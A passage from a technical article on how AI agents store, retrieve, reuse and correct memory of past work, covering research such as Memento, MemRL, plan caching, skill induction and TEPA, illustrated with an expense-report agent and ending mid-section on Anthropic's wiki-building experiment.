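| Health records | 16.9% | 13.0% | 38.9% |
| Driving | 40.5% | 32.5% | 50.9% |
| Network attacks | 60.3% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did worse with a large, unchecked memory than with a small fixed one. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, which is weak by current standards. Stronger models may be better at ignoring a bad example, but Xiong and colleagues saw the same tendency to follow past examples with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

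Some cases were poor guides even when they closely matched the new task. The researchers compared cases that had repeatedly led to bad results with the rest. Both groups' requests were about equally similar to the new tasks, but outputs based on the first group matched the stored ones much less. The agent couldn't tell the two groups apart by how similar the requests were, so it needed a record of what happened after it used each case.

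### Learning which cases help

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, built an agent for web research that keeps such a record. Its case bank holds past tasks, the plan the agent made for each and whether the plan succeeded. In the simple version, the harness retrieves the cases with the highest cosine similarity. In the learned version, a small neural network takes the current task *s* and a stored case *c* and estimates the probability that the agent will succeed if it uses that case, written *Q(s, c)*. After each task, the harness knows the outcome *r*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and trains the network to reduce this loss:

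$$L = -r \log Q(s,c) - (1 - r)\log(1 - Q(s,c))$$

The loss is smallest when *Q* was close to 1 and the agent succeeds, or when *Q* was close to 0 and the agent fails. For the next task, the harness picks the cases with the highest *Q*. The language model stays frozen, and only the small network changes.

Learned selection had a modest measured advantage. After five rounds on a set of research questions, the agent scored 85.44 with learned selection, 84.85 with similarity and 84.47 with no cases at all. The version without cases had risen from 78.65 in the first round, so most of the improvement can't have come from the case bank. Zhou and colleagues point out that they had only about 3,000 training questions, and that new ones soon added little to the bank. In a separate test, retrieving four cases worked best, and retrieving more gave slightly lower scores.

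Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, use a simpler estimate that needs no network. Every stored experience carries a single number, *Q*, for how useful it has been. The harness first discards experiences whose similarity to the request falls below a threshold and keeps the closest few. It then ranks those by a mixture of similarity and usefulness:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \lambda)\,\widehat{\text{sim}} + \lambda\,\widehat{Q}$$

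The hats mean that the harness has put both quantities on a common scale, as distances from the average measured in standard deviations. The weight λ sets the balance. After the task, the harness updates every experience that it put into the context window:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

With α = 0.1, an experience at 0.50 moves to 0.55 after a success and to 0.45 after a failure. An invented example for the Berlin request, with λ = 0.5, shows how this can change the choice:

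| Past case | Similarity | Usefulness *Q* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, paid by a client | 0.90 | 0.2 | −0.20 |
| Lyon, hotel with breakfast | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.66 |
| Conference fee with lunch | 0.70 | 0.6 | −0.45 |

Similarity alone would choose Geneva, while the combined score chooses Lyon.

An equal mix of similarity and usefulness worked best in Zhang and colleagues' tests. With similarity alone, performance levelled off early because the harness kept retrieving close matches that didn't help. With usefulness alone, performance became erratic because the harness retrieved generally successful cases that had little to do with the task.

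MemRL also tests a frozen memory on new tasks in coding, operating systems, databases and a simulated household. The average success rate was 70.9% without memory, 76.5% with plain similarity lookup and 79.4% with MemRL's learned selection. Adding memory with plain lookup raised the success rate about twice as much as learning how to choose from it did.

The two methods suit different amounts of experience. Memento's network can learn that the Geneva case is good for client trips and bad for other trips, but it needs many examples to do so. MemRL's single number is an average over every use of a case, so MemRL relies on similarity to keep the Geneva case away from the wrong tasks. Neither method can learn much from a case the agent has used only once or twice, and most of the cases a personal agent stores are used that rarely. MemRL also doesn't identify which of several retrieved cases led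 to a success. Neither method is recursive, since the learning rule stays fixed.

### Letting the agent search its own logs

In all of these methods, the harness chooses what to retrieve. The alternative is to give the agent ordinary search tools and let it look for itself. If the finance portal rejects the Berlin report, the agent can search its log for "meals" or "breakfast", read the matching lines, and open the Lyon record. If the first search finds nothing, the agent can try other words. It can also search for things it learned during the task, such as the text of an error message, which a lookup based on the original request could not have included.

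GrepMem, by Yang and colleagues, is about as simple as a retrieval system can be, with no embeddings and no index to maintain. The harness appends every message and tool result to a plain text file. After the first compaction, the model can search that file with a version of grep, a standard program that finds lines matching a pattern, or just count the matches.

A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained to use GrepMem and several other memory methods. On ContextBench, where the agent sees the questions only after reading a long stream of records, the model answered 95% to 97% of them correctly with GrepMem and at most 21% with methods that only summarised or hid old material. GrepMem also used 29% as many tokens as a MemGPT-style system, in which the model manages a notepad and a searchable archive.

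ContextBench is close to an ideal case for grep because its questions are about exact values and log entries. Users' requests are rarely that precise. The test also used single long sessions, so it shows that a model can recover details after compaction, but not that it will search for relevant work from months earlier.

Searching is slower than automatic lookup because the model has to write a query and read the results for every search. The table counts only language-model calls.

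| | Similarity lookup | Lookup where a model chooses | Agent searches the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra model calls | None | One | One or more per search |
| Preparation | Embed every item | Store items with descriptions | None for a plain text log |
| Can try a new query mid-task | No | No | Yes |
| Main risk | Retrieves a misleading match | Same, but less often if the model judges well | Agent doesn't search, or uses the wrong words |

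A prepared index can reduce the number of searches. *Introducing Agentic Search for Code and Context* (Drenova, 2026) reports a test by Entire, which sells such an index for software projects. An agent with the full project history and ordinary command-line tools answered correctly in 70 of 90 runs. With Entire's search added, it answered correctly in 81, using less than half the tokens and half the steps. The test used only nine different questions, each run ten times, so the result may not hold for others. The agent still decided what to search for and whether to search by meaning or by exact code.

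Kumar (2026), in *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, argues for searching the log because any summary written in advance may leave out what a later task needs. That argument doesn't settle whether raw logs work better than condensed notes, and an agent may need neither. theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, found that letting agents search past transcripts had no benefit on software tasks, provided they had other sources of context, even though theahura's company had built a product on the assumption that it would help. Software may be an unusual case because the code itself preserves much of the earlier work, whereas the files in a receipts folder wouldn't include the finance department's rule about breakfast.

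### When to look

An agent can have the right lesson in memory and still act without reading it, as Sonnet 4.6 often did in Anthropic's database experiment. Part of the difficulty is that a task may give no hint that there is anything to look up. The Berlin invoice is ordinary, so the agent has no obvious reason to search until finance rejects the report.

One solution is to load a short summary at the start of every session. This uses tokens, but it works even if the model doesn't search its records. Lorica recommends a small index that points to more detailed records, which is also how Claude Code's memory works. A line such as "hotel invoices: see finance_rules.md" is enough to point the model to the rule. A harness that chooses full entries this early can miss the relevant one. In the Continual-ARC puzzle test, one harness selected six entries before seeing each puzzle and loaded the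 right rule in only 40 of the 154 cases where it had one.

Searching on demand keeps the context window clear for the task. Anthropic says its memory tool lets Claude read files as it needs them because loading everything would overwhelm the window in long-running work. But the model has to recognise when it needs to search. Instructions to check the notes first can help, and so can training. Yang and colleagues rewarded their model only for its final results, not for good searches, and left it to learn when searching was worthwhile.

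For actions that are costly to get wrong, the harness can refuse to proceed until the agent has read the relevant memory. A hook for the expense agent might work like this:

```
before submit():
    if "finance_rules.md" not in files_read_this_session:
        block the action
        return "Read finance_rules.md, then check the report"
```

This guarantees that the rule is in the session's record before the agent submits anything, although the model could still misapply it. It also requires someone to decide in advance which note belongs with which action. That is easy for submitting expense reports but much harder for a task like answering email, where almost any note might matter.

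## Using past work to make the next task cheaper

Finding relevant past work is only worthwhile if the agent then does the new task better or with less effort. Researchers measure effort in steps, tokens, money or time, and reducing one doesn't always reduce the others. A model reads its whole context window at every step, so adding 2,000 tokens of saved workflows to a ten-step task adds about 20,000 tokens of reading. Providers usually charge less for text the model has just read, but an agent that takes fewer steps can still cost more to run.

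### Five ways to save effort

The expense agent took seven steps to write the Lyon report, including a wrong entry and a submission that finance rejected. It could use a record of those steps to save effort on the Berlin report in five ways.

| What the agent reuses | On the Berlin report | What must match | If it doesn't match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | It opens the receipts folder without looking for it | Files and pages are where they were | It finds nothing and has to search anyway |
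| A plan | It follows the Lyon steps with a new invoice | The goal and the rules | It gets a wrong result, as it would by following the Geneva report |
| A script | It fills in both lines with one function call | The inputs and the portal's fields | The function fails, or enters wrong figures without an error |
| A procedure for a smaller model | A cheaper model writes the report | The procedure covers every hard decision | The smaller model has to improvise |
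| A dead end | It doesn't enter the full hotel total | The reason for the failure still holds | It avoids a method that would now work |

Avoiding the dead end would cut the next report from seven steps to five, because the agent would no longer enter the wrong total and submit it. But if the avoided method later started to work, the agent would have trouble noticing, because it would no longer be trying it.

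An agent that reuses saved text still has to carry out each step itself, so it may not take fewer steps. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, ran Agent Workflow Memory on WebArena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With workflows, the agent's success rate rose from 32.7% to 36.3%, but its average number of steps per task also rose, from 5.6 to 5.9. Ouyang and colleagues reported that an agent using ReasoningBank took about 16% fewer steps on WebArena than the same agent without memory. Averages like these can mislead, because an agent that gives up early also takes few steps.

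### Giving a saved plan to a cheaper model

Planning often costs an agent much more than acting. Zhang, Wornow and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Plan Caching*, had a large model plan each kind of task the first time and a small model adapt the saved plan after that. In outline, their method works like this:

```
keyword = small_model("What is the goal of this request?")
if keyword is in the cache:
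    planner = small model, with the saved plan
else:
    planner = large model
alternate between planning and acting until the task is done
if the large model planned it and the task succeeded:
    remove names and numbers from the plan
    save the plan under the keyword
```

One question in their tests asked for Costco's working capital ratio, which is current assets divided by current liabilities. The large model planned to get both totals from the balance sheet, and a second model with access to the documents found them. The system saved this plan under the keyword "working capital ratio". When a later question asked for the same ratio at Best Buy, the small model followed the saved plan with the new company and year.

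The keyword has to match exactly. Comparing whole requests by similarity worked less well because names and dates influenced the match too much. A plan for answering a question about Costco can be reused for the same question about Best Buy, but not necessarily for a different question about Costco.

The table gives the total cost of each test and the share of correct answers. FinanceBench has questions about company accounts, TabMWP has maths problems with tables, QASPER has questions about scientific papers, and GAIA has varied research tasks.

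| Test | Large model plans | Small model plans | Plan caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | $4.03, 91.0% | $0.21, 54.0% | $1.86, 85.5% |
| TabMWP | $3.35, 83.0% | $0.19, 55.5% | $2.03, 82.0% |
| QASPER | $2.14, 58.0% | $0.21, 53.0% | $0.78, 57.0% |
| GAIA | $69.02, 37.6% | $3.16, 19.4% | $16.27, 37.0% |

Zhang and colleagues report that caching cut costs by an average of 50% across all their tests while keeping 97% of the large model's accuracy. On 100 FinanceBench questions, it also cut the total time by 27%, from 1,959 seconds to 1,425. Extracting keywords and writing plans added about 1% to the cost. Even with caching, the large planner accounted for 94% of the spending on FinanceBench, because more than half of the questions had no saved plan.

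In a test of 200 FinanceBench questions, caching saved $2.17 but led to 11 more wrong answers. That might be a good trade for a rough survey of company accounts but a bad one for tax returns.

Looser matching reduced both cost and accuracy further. When the system accepted keywords that were more than 80% similar, the cost fell to $1.15 and accuracy to 83%. With a 60% threshold, they fell to $0.93 and 77%. The small model used saved plans more often, but more of them were for the wrong kind of question.

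The plan's level of detail also mattered. When the small model received the full record of a past task, it answered only 72% of the FinanceBench questions correctly, and the test cost slightly more than with shortened plans. According to *MIND-Skill* (2026), which describes a method for writing skills, a skill that keeps particular names and fields doesn't transfer to other tasks, while one that states only the general aim adds nothing to the request. For the expense agent, "enter 376 euros" is too specific and "complete the report correctly" is too general.

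A plan cache also starts empty. In one FinanceBench run, the first fifth of the questions accounted for 32% of the total cost and the last fifth for about 11%, though the decline was uneven. GAIA's tasks rarely repeat, so few of the initial plans came from the cache. Most of the savings came later in each task, when the agent had to revise its plan and could reuse the structure of an earlier one.

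### Replacing steps with a program

A saved plan still needs a model to carry it out. Agent Skill Induction, the method that Wang, Gandhi and colleagues developed, turns successful sequences of actions on a website into Python functions. The agent can then call a function as a single step. After each task, the method works as follows:

1. As in Agent Workflow Memory, a model picks out the tasks that succeeded.
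2. The harness removes steps that caused errors, and a model shortens the agent's reasoning.
3. A model writes one or more functions and rewrites the original sequence of actions to call them.
4. The harness removes every ordinary action after the last function call.
5. The agent runs this shortened sequence on the same task and then finishes the task itself.
6. The harness keeps the functions if the model judges the task complete, the agent used at least one of them, and every function call changed the page.

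The fourth step prevents a false pass. If the original sequence ended by sending the correct answer to the user, replaying it would send that answer even if the new functions were broken. Removing the ending forces the agent to find the answer again. This test is strict. The method added functions after 15.6% of the tasks on the shopping site, while Agent Workflow Memory added workflows after 31.4%.

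On WebArena, the agent averaged 5.0 steps, 11% fewer than the plain agent (5.6) and 15% fewer than Agent Workflow Memory (5.9). It also completed more tasks, at 40.4%. A further test on the shopping site suggests that most of the gain in success came from checking what the agent saved. The success rate was 32.6% with unchecked text workflows and 39.0% with checked ones. Using checked functions that the agent could call, instead of checked text, raised the success rate only slightly, to 40.1%, but reduced the number of steps.

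Wang and colleagues also wrote longer, repetitive tasks, such as adding several products to a cart. Across five websites, the plain agent took an average of 24.5 steps, the agent with text workflows took 20.6, and the agent with functions took 15.0. One task was to change two addresses after the user had moved house. The plain agent used all 50 of its allowed steps without finishing, the agent with text workflows finished in 27, and the agent with functions finished in four.

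These counts cover only the steps in the solutions. They leave out the work of writing the functions and repeating the original task to check them, so they don't show how much the agent saved overall.

Some of the functions didn't transfer to other websites. On the test shopping site, the agent learned a function that sorted products by choosing from a drop-down menu. The retailer Target's website opens a sidebar instead, so the function couldn't work there. The agent usually noticed this and rarely tried the function. Its product search function did transfer, and on ten shopping tasks on Target's site the agent averaged 3.4 steps, compared with 5.4 for the plain agent.

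### Deciding whether to run a saved skill

Ren, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *FlowEvo*, added a way to use a saved skill that doesn't quite fit. Each skill contains code, a description of its inputs, tests where possible, and a record of how it has performed. When a new task arrives, the system chooses one of three routes:

- If a skill fits and passes its checks, the system runs the code directly.
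- If a skill is related but can't run safely, the model reads a short version of it while planning.
- If nothing relevant exists, the model plans from scratch.

A skill that fails its checks can still serve as guidance. For the expense agent, a function written for the old finance form might not run on a new one, but it would still show the model that breakfast needs its own line.

The system used GPT-4o-mini and started each test with no skills. The table compares its average tokens per task and success rate with those of ExpeL, which saves written insights.

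| Test | FlowEvo | ExpeL |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 9,329 tokens, 85.6% | 32,958 tokens, 46.3% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 541 tokens, 97.1% | 552 tokens, 92.1% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 1,532 tokens, 75.9% | 1,260 tokens, 67.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 880 tokens, 95.1% | 883 tokens, 89.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2,230 tokens, 79.6% | 787 tokens, 73.8% |

The large saving appears only on ALFWorld, where six types of task recur with different objects and rooms. In one run of 134 tasks, the agent first reused a skill after about ten tasks, and its token use then dropped sharply. It ran saved skills directly on 101 tasks and succeeded on 99 of them. The maths and programming problems are mostly unique, so the agent could replay little of its past work. Ren and colleagues attribute the better scores on those problems to using saved patterns as guidance and to trying methods that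 need more computation only when one that needed less had failed.

Newer models have less accuracy to gain from memory, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 already scored 86.6% on ALFWorld without it in tests by Lu and colleagues. They could still use fewer tokens by not exploring the same kind of room again.

Partial matches can help, as they did in household tasks that required examining an object under a lamp. The system found a matching skill in 15 of 18 attempts at these tasks. Running the skill never completed the task, but the success rate for this type still rose by 28 points.

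A poor match can also do harm. For each skill in use, the system compares success rates on similar tasks with and without that skill. In one run, 2 of 14 attempts succeeded with a skill for moving two objects, compared with 1 of 3 without it, so the system stopped using it. With only three attempts for comparison, the skill may have been no worse than having none, but dropping it was probably still sensible because it so rarely led to success.

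### Learning from work that succeeded slowly

All of these methods save procedures that worked, but a successful procedure can still be wasteful. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, from IBM Research, gives the example of an agent that empties an online shopping cart by removing items one at a time, when a single command would empty it. A system that saves every successful procedure would save this slow one too.

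IBM's system instead uses a model to find repeated operations and unnecessary steps in successful runs. The model traces the waste to the decision that caused it, identifies a better alternative and writes an "optimization tip". For the shopping cart, the tip is to use the single command instead of the item-by-item loop when a task requires removing everything. Without that condition, the agent could empty the cart when the user wants to keep an item.

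The model can only write such a tip if it knows that a faster command exists, and the record of a slow success may not include that command. For example, an agent that always types in receipts by hand won't learn from its own record that the finance portal accepts a spreadsheet. It would need to read the portal's documentation or try another method.

The system also writes tips from clean successes and from recoveries after errors. On new tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday work across apps such as email and shopping, the tips raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 69.6% to 73.2%, and the share of scenarios in which it completed every version of a task from 50.0% to 64.3%. On the easiest of the tasks the tips came from, however, the success rate fell from 100% to 94.4%, perhaps because the agent had no room to improve and the extra text distracted it.

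The study describes a plausible way to make the agent more efficient, but its results show only that the agent became more successful. It doesn't report how many steps or tokens the agent used, how much it cost to run, or what effect the optimization tips had on their own.

### When reuse pays for itself

Like a note, a skill has to save more work than it takes to write and use. For a skill, the estimate also has to include the chance that reuse fails.

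Let *c*₀ be the cost of doing a task from scratch and *c*₁ the cost of trying to do it with the skill. The attempt works with probability *p*. Otherwise the agent notices the failure and redoes the task from scratch. Looking up and maintaining the skill costs *r* per task, and writing it costs *w* once. The expected cost of *n* repeats with the skill is

$$w + n\left(c_1 + r + (1-p)c_0\right)$$

Without the skill, the repeats would cost *nc*₀. Subtracting the first cost from the second gives the saving:

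$$n(pc_0 - c_1 - r) - w$$

Suppose an agent uses 100,000 tokens to complete an expense report from scratch and 30,000 with a skill. Looking up and maintaining the skill takes 5,000 tokens per report, and writing the skill takes 80,000.

| Chance that reuse works | Average saving per repeat, before the writing cost | When the skill pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55,000 tokens | 2nd repeat |
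| 50% | 15,000 tokens | 6th repeat |
| 30% | −5,000 tokens | Never |

The skill can only produce a net saving if *p* is greater than (*c*₁ + *r*)/*c*₀, which is 35% here. Below that, every repeat of the task adds to the loss, so making the skill easier to write wouldn't help.

Detecting a mismatch early does help. If the agent could tell that a skill didn't fit after using only a tenth of *c*₁, then at *p* = 30% an attempt would use 11,100 tokens on average instead of 30,000, and the skill would save 13,900 tokens per repeat. By the 6th repeat, it would have saved more tokens than it took to create, which would never happen without early detection. This is a good reason to check a skill's inputs before running it, as FlowEvo does.

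The formula assumes that the agent notices every failure. If the skill enters a wrong figure and the finance department accepts it, the agent records a success and a saving, even though the user's expense report is incorrect. Tasks where errors are serious and hard to detect therefore need a higher *p* than the token calculation gives.

Savings from skills count as recursive improvement only if the agent learns to write new skills at a lower *w* or with a higher *p*. Plan caching, Agent Skill Induction and FlowEvo use fixed procedures for writing skills, so their savings come from accumulating more skills.

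### Comparing memory with plain search

The calculation above compares using a skill with starting from scratch, but an agent could also search its old records. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more elaborate memory works better than such a search. It compared 11 memory systems with plain retrieval, which splits the raw history into chunks and finds the most relevant ones. The tests used three language models and three benchmarks, mostly with questions about long conversations.

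The elaborate systems scored below two rounds of plain retrieval in 90 of the 99 combinations. Some of that gap came from the second round of searching, but the elaborate systems also scored below a single round in 75 combinations. Many also cost substantially more to run. "Net value" in this study refers to accuracy, so it can be negative even when a system saves money.

He and colleagues compare memory systems with single-round retrieval. They call the questions that only the memory system answers its "benefit" and the questions that only retrieval answers its "tax". Both come from rewriting the history. Combining scattered facts can make an answer easier to find, but a summary may leave out a detail, spread it over several notes or word it so differently that a search no longer finds it. Some systems kept nearly all the relevant information but still scored poorly because they couldn't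 retrieve it.

Searching the original history alongside the rewritten memory raised one system, SimpleMem, from 73.6% to 82.8% on LongMemEval, a test of recall from past conversations. A simpler method, two rounds of plain retrieval, scored only slightly lower with the same model, at 81.4%.

In another experiment, the researchers saved past questions and the evidence that answered them, so that a later search could find the same evidence sooner. They call this recursive memory, although the procedure for saving and searching stayed the same. Using this memory raised scores on PersonaMem-v2, a test of personalised answers, by 0.1 to 3.6 points.

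Recalling a conversation is different from repeating a task. In a smaller set of tests, the researchers gave agents either old task records or lessons and workflows drawn from them. The condensed versions sometimes worked better than the full records on website tasks, where the records are long, but several worked worse on tasks that used software tools. The tests used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and a larger one might handle long records better.

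This changes the break-even calculation. If the expense agent could write a report for 45,000 tokens by finding and rereading an old one, the skill's savings should be measured against that instead of the 100,000 tokens for starting from scratch. Even if the skill worked 90% of the time, it would then save only 5,500 tokens per repeat and recover the tokens spent writing it on the 15th repeat instead of the 2nd. The skill would still be worth writing for a weekly report, but not for a yearly one.

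### Proposing a better method to the user

The agent could also review its whole history and suggest a change that removes a task, instead of waiting for the task and then looking for a more efficient way to do it. For example, if it notices that the user forwards a hotel invoice every week and asks the agent to file it, it could offer to file such invoices as they arrive.

To make this suggestion, the agent has to recognise the same chore when requests word it differently. IBM's system organises tips with a method that could also do this. A model divides each past task into parts, such as logging in or retrieving data, and writes a general description of each part. Getting a Spotify password and getting a Venmo password both become "retrieve service account credentials". The system turns these descriptions into vectors and groups those with a similarity of about 0.85 or more.

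An agent could then multiply how often each group of chores occurs by its average cost and rank the groups from highest total to lowest. The break-even formula would show which ones are worth automating. As related future work, He and colleagues suggest using a user's habits to predict what they will need, much as a recommendation system does.

An agent can also find a better method by learning from how people do the work. *Work2Skill* (2026) turns recordings of people using a computer into skills. Its instructions tell the model to inspect images from the start, the critical moments and the end of a recording, and not to assume that the task succeeded just because the recording is complete. The model works from one recorded episode at a time, so it doesn't have to discover which chores recur.

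An agent can't reliably infer what the user wants automated from frequency alone. For example, the log may show that the user reads every expense report for two minutes before approving it. That may be the only time anyone checks the figures, even though it looks like a repeated delay. The agent can propose removing the step, but only the user knows why it is there.

The savings reported for plan caching, Agent Skill Induction and FlowEvo don't show whether such proposals would work. In those tests, agents worked on assigned tasks, and no user had to accept or reject a new way of working. A direct test would need to record how many proposals people accept and how much time they spend on the chore before and after, including time reading proposals and checking the automated work.

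That reading time could matter a lot. If an agent makes 20 proposals and each takes three minutes to consider, the user spends an hour on them. If the user accepts two and each saves two minutes a week, it takes 15 weeks to recover that hour, even if both automations work perfectly.

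## Correcting, condensing and deleting what is stored

Reusing past work saves effort only while that work is still right. An agent's memory tends to become less reliable as it grows, even if every note was correct when the agent wrote it. Suppose the finance department changes its form in May to include breakfast in the hotel total. The expense agent's lesson about splitting the bill is now wrong, its workflow refers to a Meals line that no longer exists, and its function returns two figures for a form with one box.

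AAIF's *Agent memory*, a guide to common designs, describes how memory files gradually collect old decisions, duplicates, debugging notes and guesses alongside guidance that still applies. The files stay readable but become harder to trust. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a survey of 435 papers which found that researchers have paid less attention to this problem than to storage and search.

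Saving a correction doesn't remove the note it corrects. In an example from tianpan.co's *The Agent That Remembers What You Took Back* (2026), a user changes a preference and the agent saves the change. A later search still returns the old preference, because the old note matches the words "anniversary dinner" slightly better than the new one does.

Similarity scores are little help in telling whether a new note contradicts a stored one or repeats it. "Finance wants breakfast on a separate line" and "Finance wants breakfast on the hotel line" contradict each other but share most of their words. "Put hotel meals in their own row" agrees with the first sentence but shares no words with it. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) tested whether cosine similarity could tell a contradiction from a duplicate. Cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

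### When memory is worse than none

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much harm outdated records can do. A simulated agent chose a tool for each of 160 tasks, in four phases of 40. The right choice was stable in the first phase, drifted slightly in the second, reversed in the third and went back in the fourth. The agent could learn of these changes only from the results of its choices. *TEPA* repeated the test with 50 random streams of tasks.

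A memory that kept every record did well in the first two phases, because its records were still correct. The table shows what happened during the reversal.

| Memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.309 |
| Keeps every record (append-only) | 0.210 |
| Keeps the latest success for each kind of task | 0.210 |
| Clears everything after a failure | 0.796 |
| TEPA | 0.950 |

Keeping only the latest success didn't help because the agent went on following the old record and failing, so it rarely had a new success to store. The pattern was the same when the agent's choices ran real code on real data files. Append-only memory scored 0.203, no memory scored 0.298 and TEPA scored 0.950.

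TEPA files each record under a key, which identifies its subject, and gives it a value, which is the current claim. For the expense agent, the key might be "breakfast on the finance form" and the value "separate line". The harness counts how often later evidence supports the record (*s*) and how often it conflicts (*f*), and estimates how likely the record is to be valid:

$$q = \frac{s + 1}{s + f + 2}$$

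It withdraws the record if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three outcomes. A withdrawn record no longer appears in searches but stays in an archive, and it can return if new evidence supports it.

The recent success rate matters most for a rule with a long history. After eight accepted reports, the breakfast rule has a *q* of 9/10, and Finance would have to reject 21 reports in a row before *q* fell below 0.3. If the harness calculates the recent rate from only the last three reports, two rejections bring it down to 0.33 and the harness removes the rule. TEPA then needs three pieces of supporting evidence before it proposes a replacement, so an agent that writes one report a week could spend several weeks without a rule.

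A direct correction makes the counting unnecessary. In a separate test, a language model answered questions about facts that later statements had updated. Keeping the latest value for each key scored 0.890, the same as TEPA, while append-only memory scored 0.583. TEPA's extra machinery is useful when the agent has to infer a change from its own failures.

Zhou and colleagues also give a condition under which append-only memory is worse than none:

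$$\xi \eta > b$$

Here ξ is the chance that a search returns an outdated record, η is the chance that the agent then follows it, and *b* is the benefit from records that are still correct. If a search returns the old breakfast rule half the time and the agent follows it 80% of the time, the rule spoils 40% of reports. The rest of the memory would have to raise the success rate by 40 percentage points to offset this.

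The figures of 0.21 and 0.31 come from a fixed program, not a language model. A capable model might distrust a rule that had just failed twice, which would lower η. The experiment is good evidence that outdated memory can do more harm than good, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real agents.

TEPA's advantage also varied. In a test with changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that tried out new records before using them scored 0.872 during the reversal, compared with 0.138 for append-only memory. But an agent with no memory scored 0.837, and over the whole test its results were statistically indistinguishable from TEPA's. TEPA avoided the harm that append-only memory caused, but showed no clear benefit over having no memory.

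TEPA also depends on correct keys. When 20% of the keys were wrong, its score during the reversal fell from 0.950 to 0.777. It scored only 0.040 on questions that required several linked facts. On a very long stream of facts, it scored zero, while append-only memory scored 0.350.

### Ways to update a memory

Once an agent finds a problem in its notes, it has several possible repairs.

| Operation | Example | Main risk |
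|---|---|---|
| Add | Save the first rule about breakfast | Duplicates and contradictions build up |
| Merge | Turn notes on hotel breakfasts and conference lunches into one rule about meals | The new rule covers a case that needs different treatment |
| Replace | Change "separate line" to "in the hotel total" | A one-off exception overwrites a standing rule |
| Expire | Stop using a discount code after 31 December | The end date was a guess |
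| Delete | Remove an old bank account number | Copies survive elsewhere |

The trip to Geneva shows why replacing an old rule with a new one is risky. The client wanted the whole hotel bill on one line, which contradicted the finance department's rule but didn't change it. An agent that kept only the latest instruction would have lost a rule that still applied to every other trip. The agent should have limited the new note to that client.

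Expiry works well for a discount code, which has a known end date. Most procedures don't have one, and a two-year-old rule may still be good. The harness could check an old procedure before relying on it, then decide whether to remove it.

Deleting a fact is hard because it may appear in the log, a lesson, a summary and a saved form. According to tianpan.co, these entries may share no words, so the system has to work out which ones are about the same thing. Marking an outdated fact as invalid is usually better than erasing it, because the agent can still explain old decisions that relied on it. A user who asks the agent to forget something private presumably wants the archived copies deleted too.

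Links from a note to its source help with all these repairs, but only if the agent follows them. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gave models a condensed memory containing a restriction that a newer record had withdrawn. The models could check only a few of their notes, and they often relied on the old restriction without checking it. Better rules for choosing which notes to check restored accurate decisions.

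### Two dates for every fact

A memory can avoid some of these problems by recording both when a fact held and when the agent learned it. Suppose that on 3 March a user asks for window seats on flights. On 20 June, the user mentions having preferred aisle seats since a knee operation on 1 June. The memory would then hold three records:

| Seat | True from | True until | Recorded | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
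| Window | 3 March | No end date | 3 March | 20 June |
| Window | 3 March | 1 June | 20 June | |
| Aisle | 1 June | No end date | 20 June | |

For a new booking, the harness looks for a record that has no end date and hasn't been withdrawn, and finds the preference for an aisle seat. If the user asks why the agent booked a window seat on 10 June, the harness looks up what the memory held that day. Only the top record existed then, so the agent followed the best information it had, even though the preference had already changed. A memory with only one date per fact would make that booking look like a careless mistake, or would have no trace of the old preference.

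tianpan.co's *Your Agent's Memory Needs Two Clocks* (2026) argues that investigating an agent's mistakes requires this kind of record. A trajectory shows what the agent did, but repeating its search today would return different notes, because the agent has corrected and reorganised its memory since.

The dates can be inaccurate because users often don't say when a preference changed. If a user says "I prefer aisle seats now," the agent can record when it was told but has to guess when the change happened.

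### Reworking memory between sessions

The middle of a task is a bad time for an agent to clean up its memory, because it sees only one task at a time and the user is waiting. Researchers at Letta, which makes software for agents with memory, and at UC Berkeley proposed sleep-time compute (2025), in which a model reorganises its existing context between interactions so that it has less computation to do when the next question arrives. PyTorchKR notes that the comparison with sleep explains the design and is not evidence that agents remember as brains do.

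Several products now do something similar. OpenAI's Codex summarises past sessions into text files while those sessions are idle, according to Kumar. Anthropic launched a feature called dreaming as a research preview in May 2026, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on the launch talk. Each dream uses one existing memory and up to 100 session transcripts to produce a new memory, which takes from minutes to a few hours, according to *Claude Managed Agents Dreams*, a set of notes on the product. The dream merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds lessons from the transcripts. The developer can include instructions on what to keep.

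Anthropic tested whether dreaming could correct a mistaken note that Claude made while playing *Pokémon Red*. The player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. Claude used a nearby building as a landmark but wrongly noted that it was east of the mountain. When Claude left the building, it therefore recorded Mt. Moon as finished and walked away from it.

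Claude then fell off the ledge and concluded that it had gone too far west. 机器之心 reports that it fell three times and finally retreated to a town before the mountain. Dreaming compared the note with the session log, found the error and rewrote the note. With the rewritten note, Claude crossed the mountain and reached the next city at action 1,935. Neither the run with the wrong note nor a run with no memory got that far.

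This is a single mistake in a single game, so it shows that the method can work but not how reliably. The case was also favourable because the log contained the right answer. The expense agent could not learn about a new finance form by checking old logs if it had not submitted a report since the form changed.

### The wiki experiments

Dreaming can also build something new from stored material, such as the company wiki that Anthropic compared with search. Agents running Opus 5 built it from about 350,000 internal files (some 420 million tokens) from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Over 128 sessions, they explored the files, wrote linked pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the originals. Each session continued from the last, and the agents used a shared log to coordinate. The finished wiki had 222 pages and 12,893 links.

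机器之心 gives the scores on the 25 test questions after 2 sessions and after all 128:

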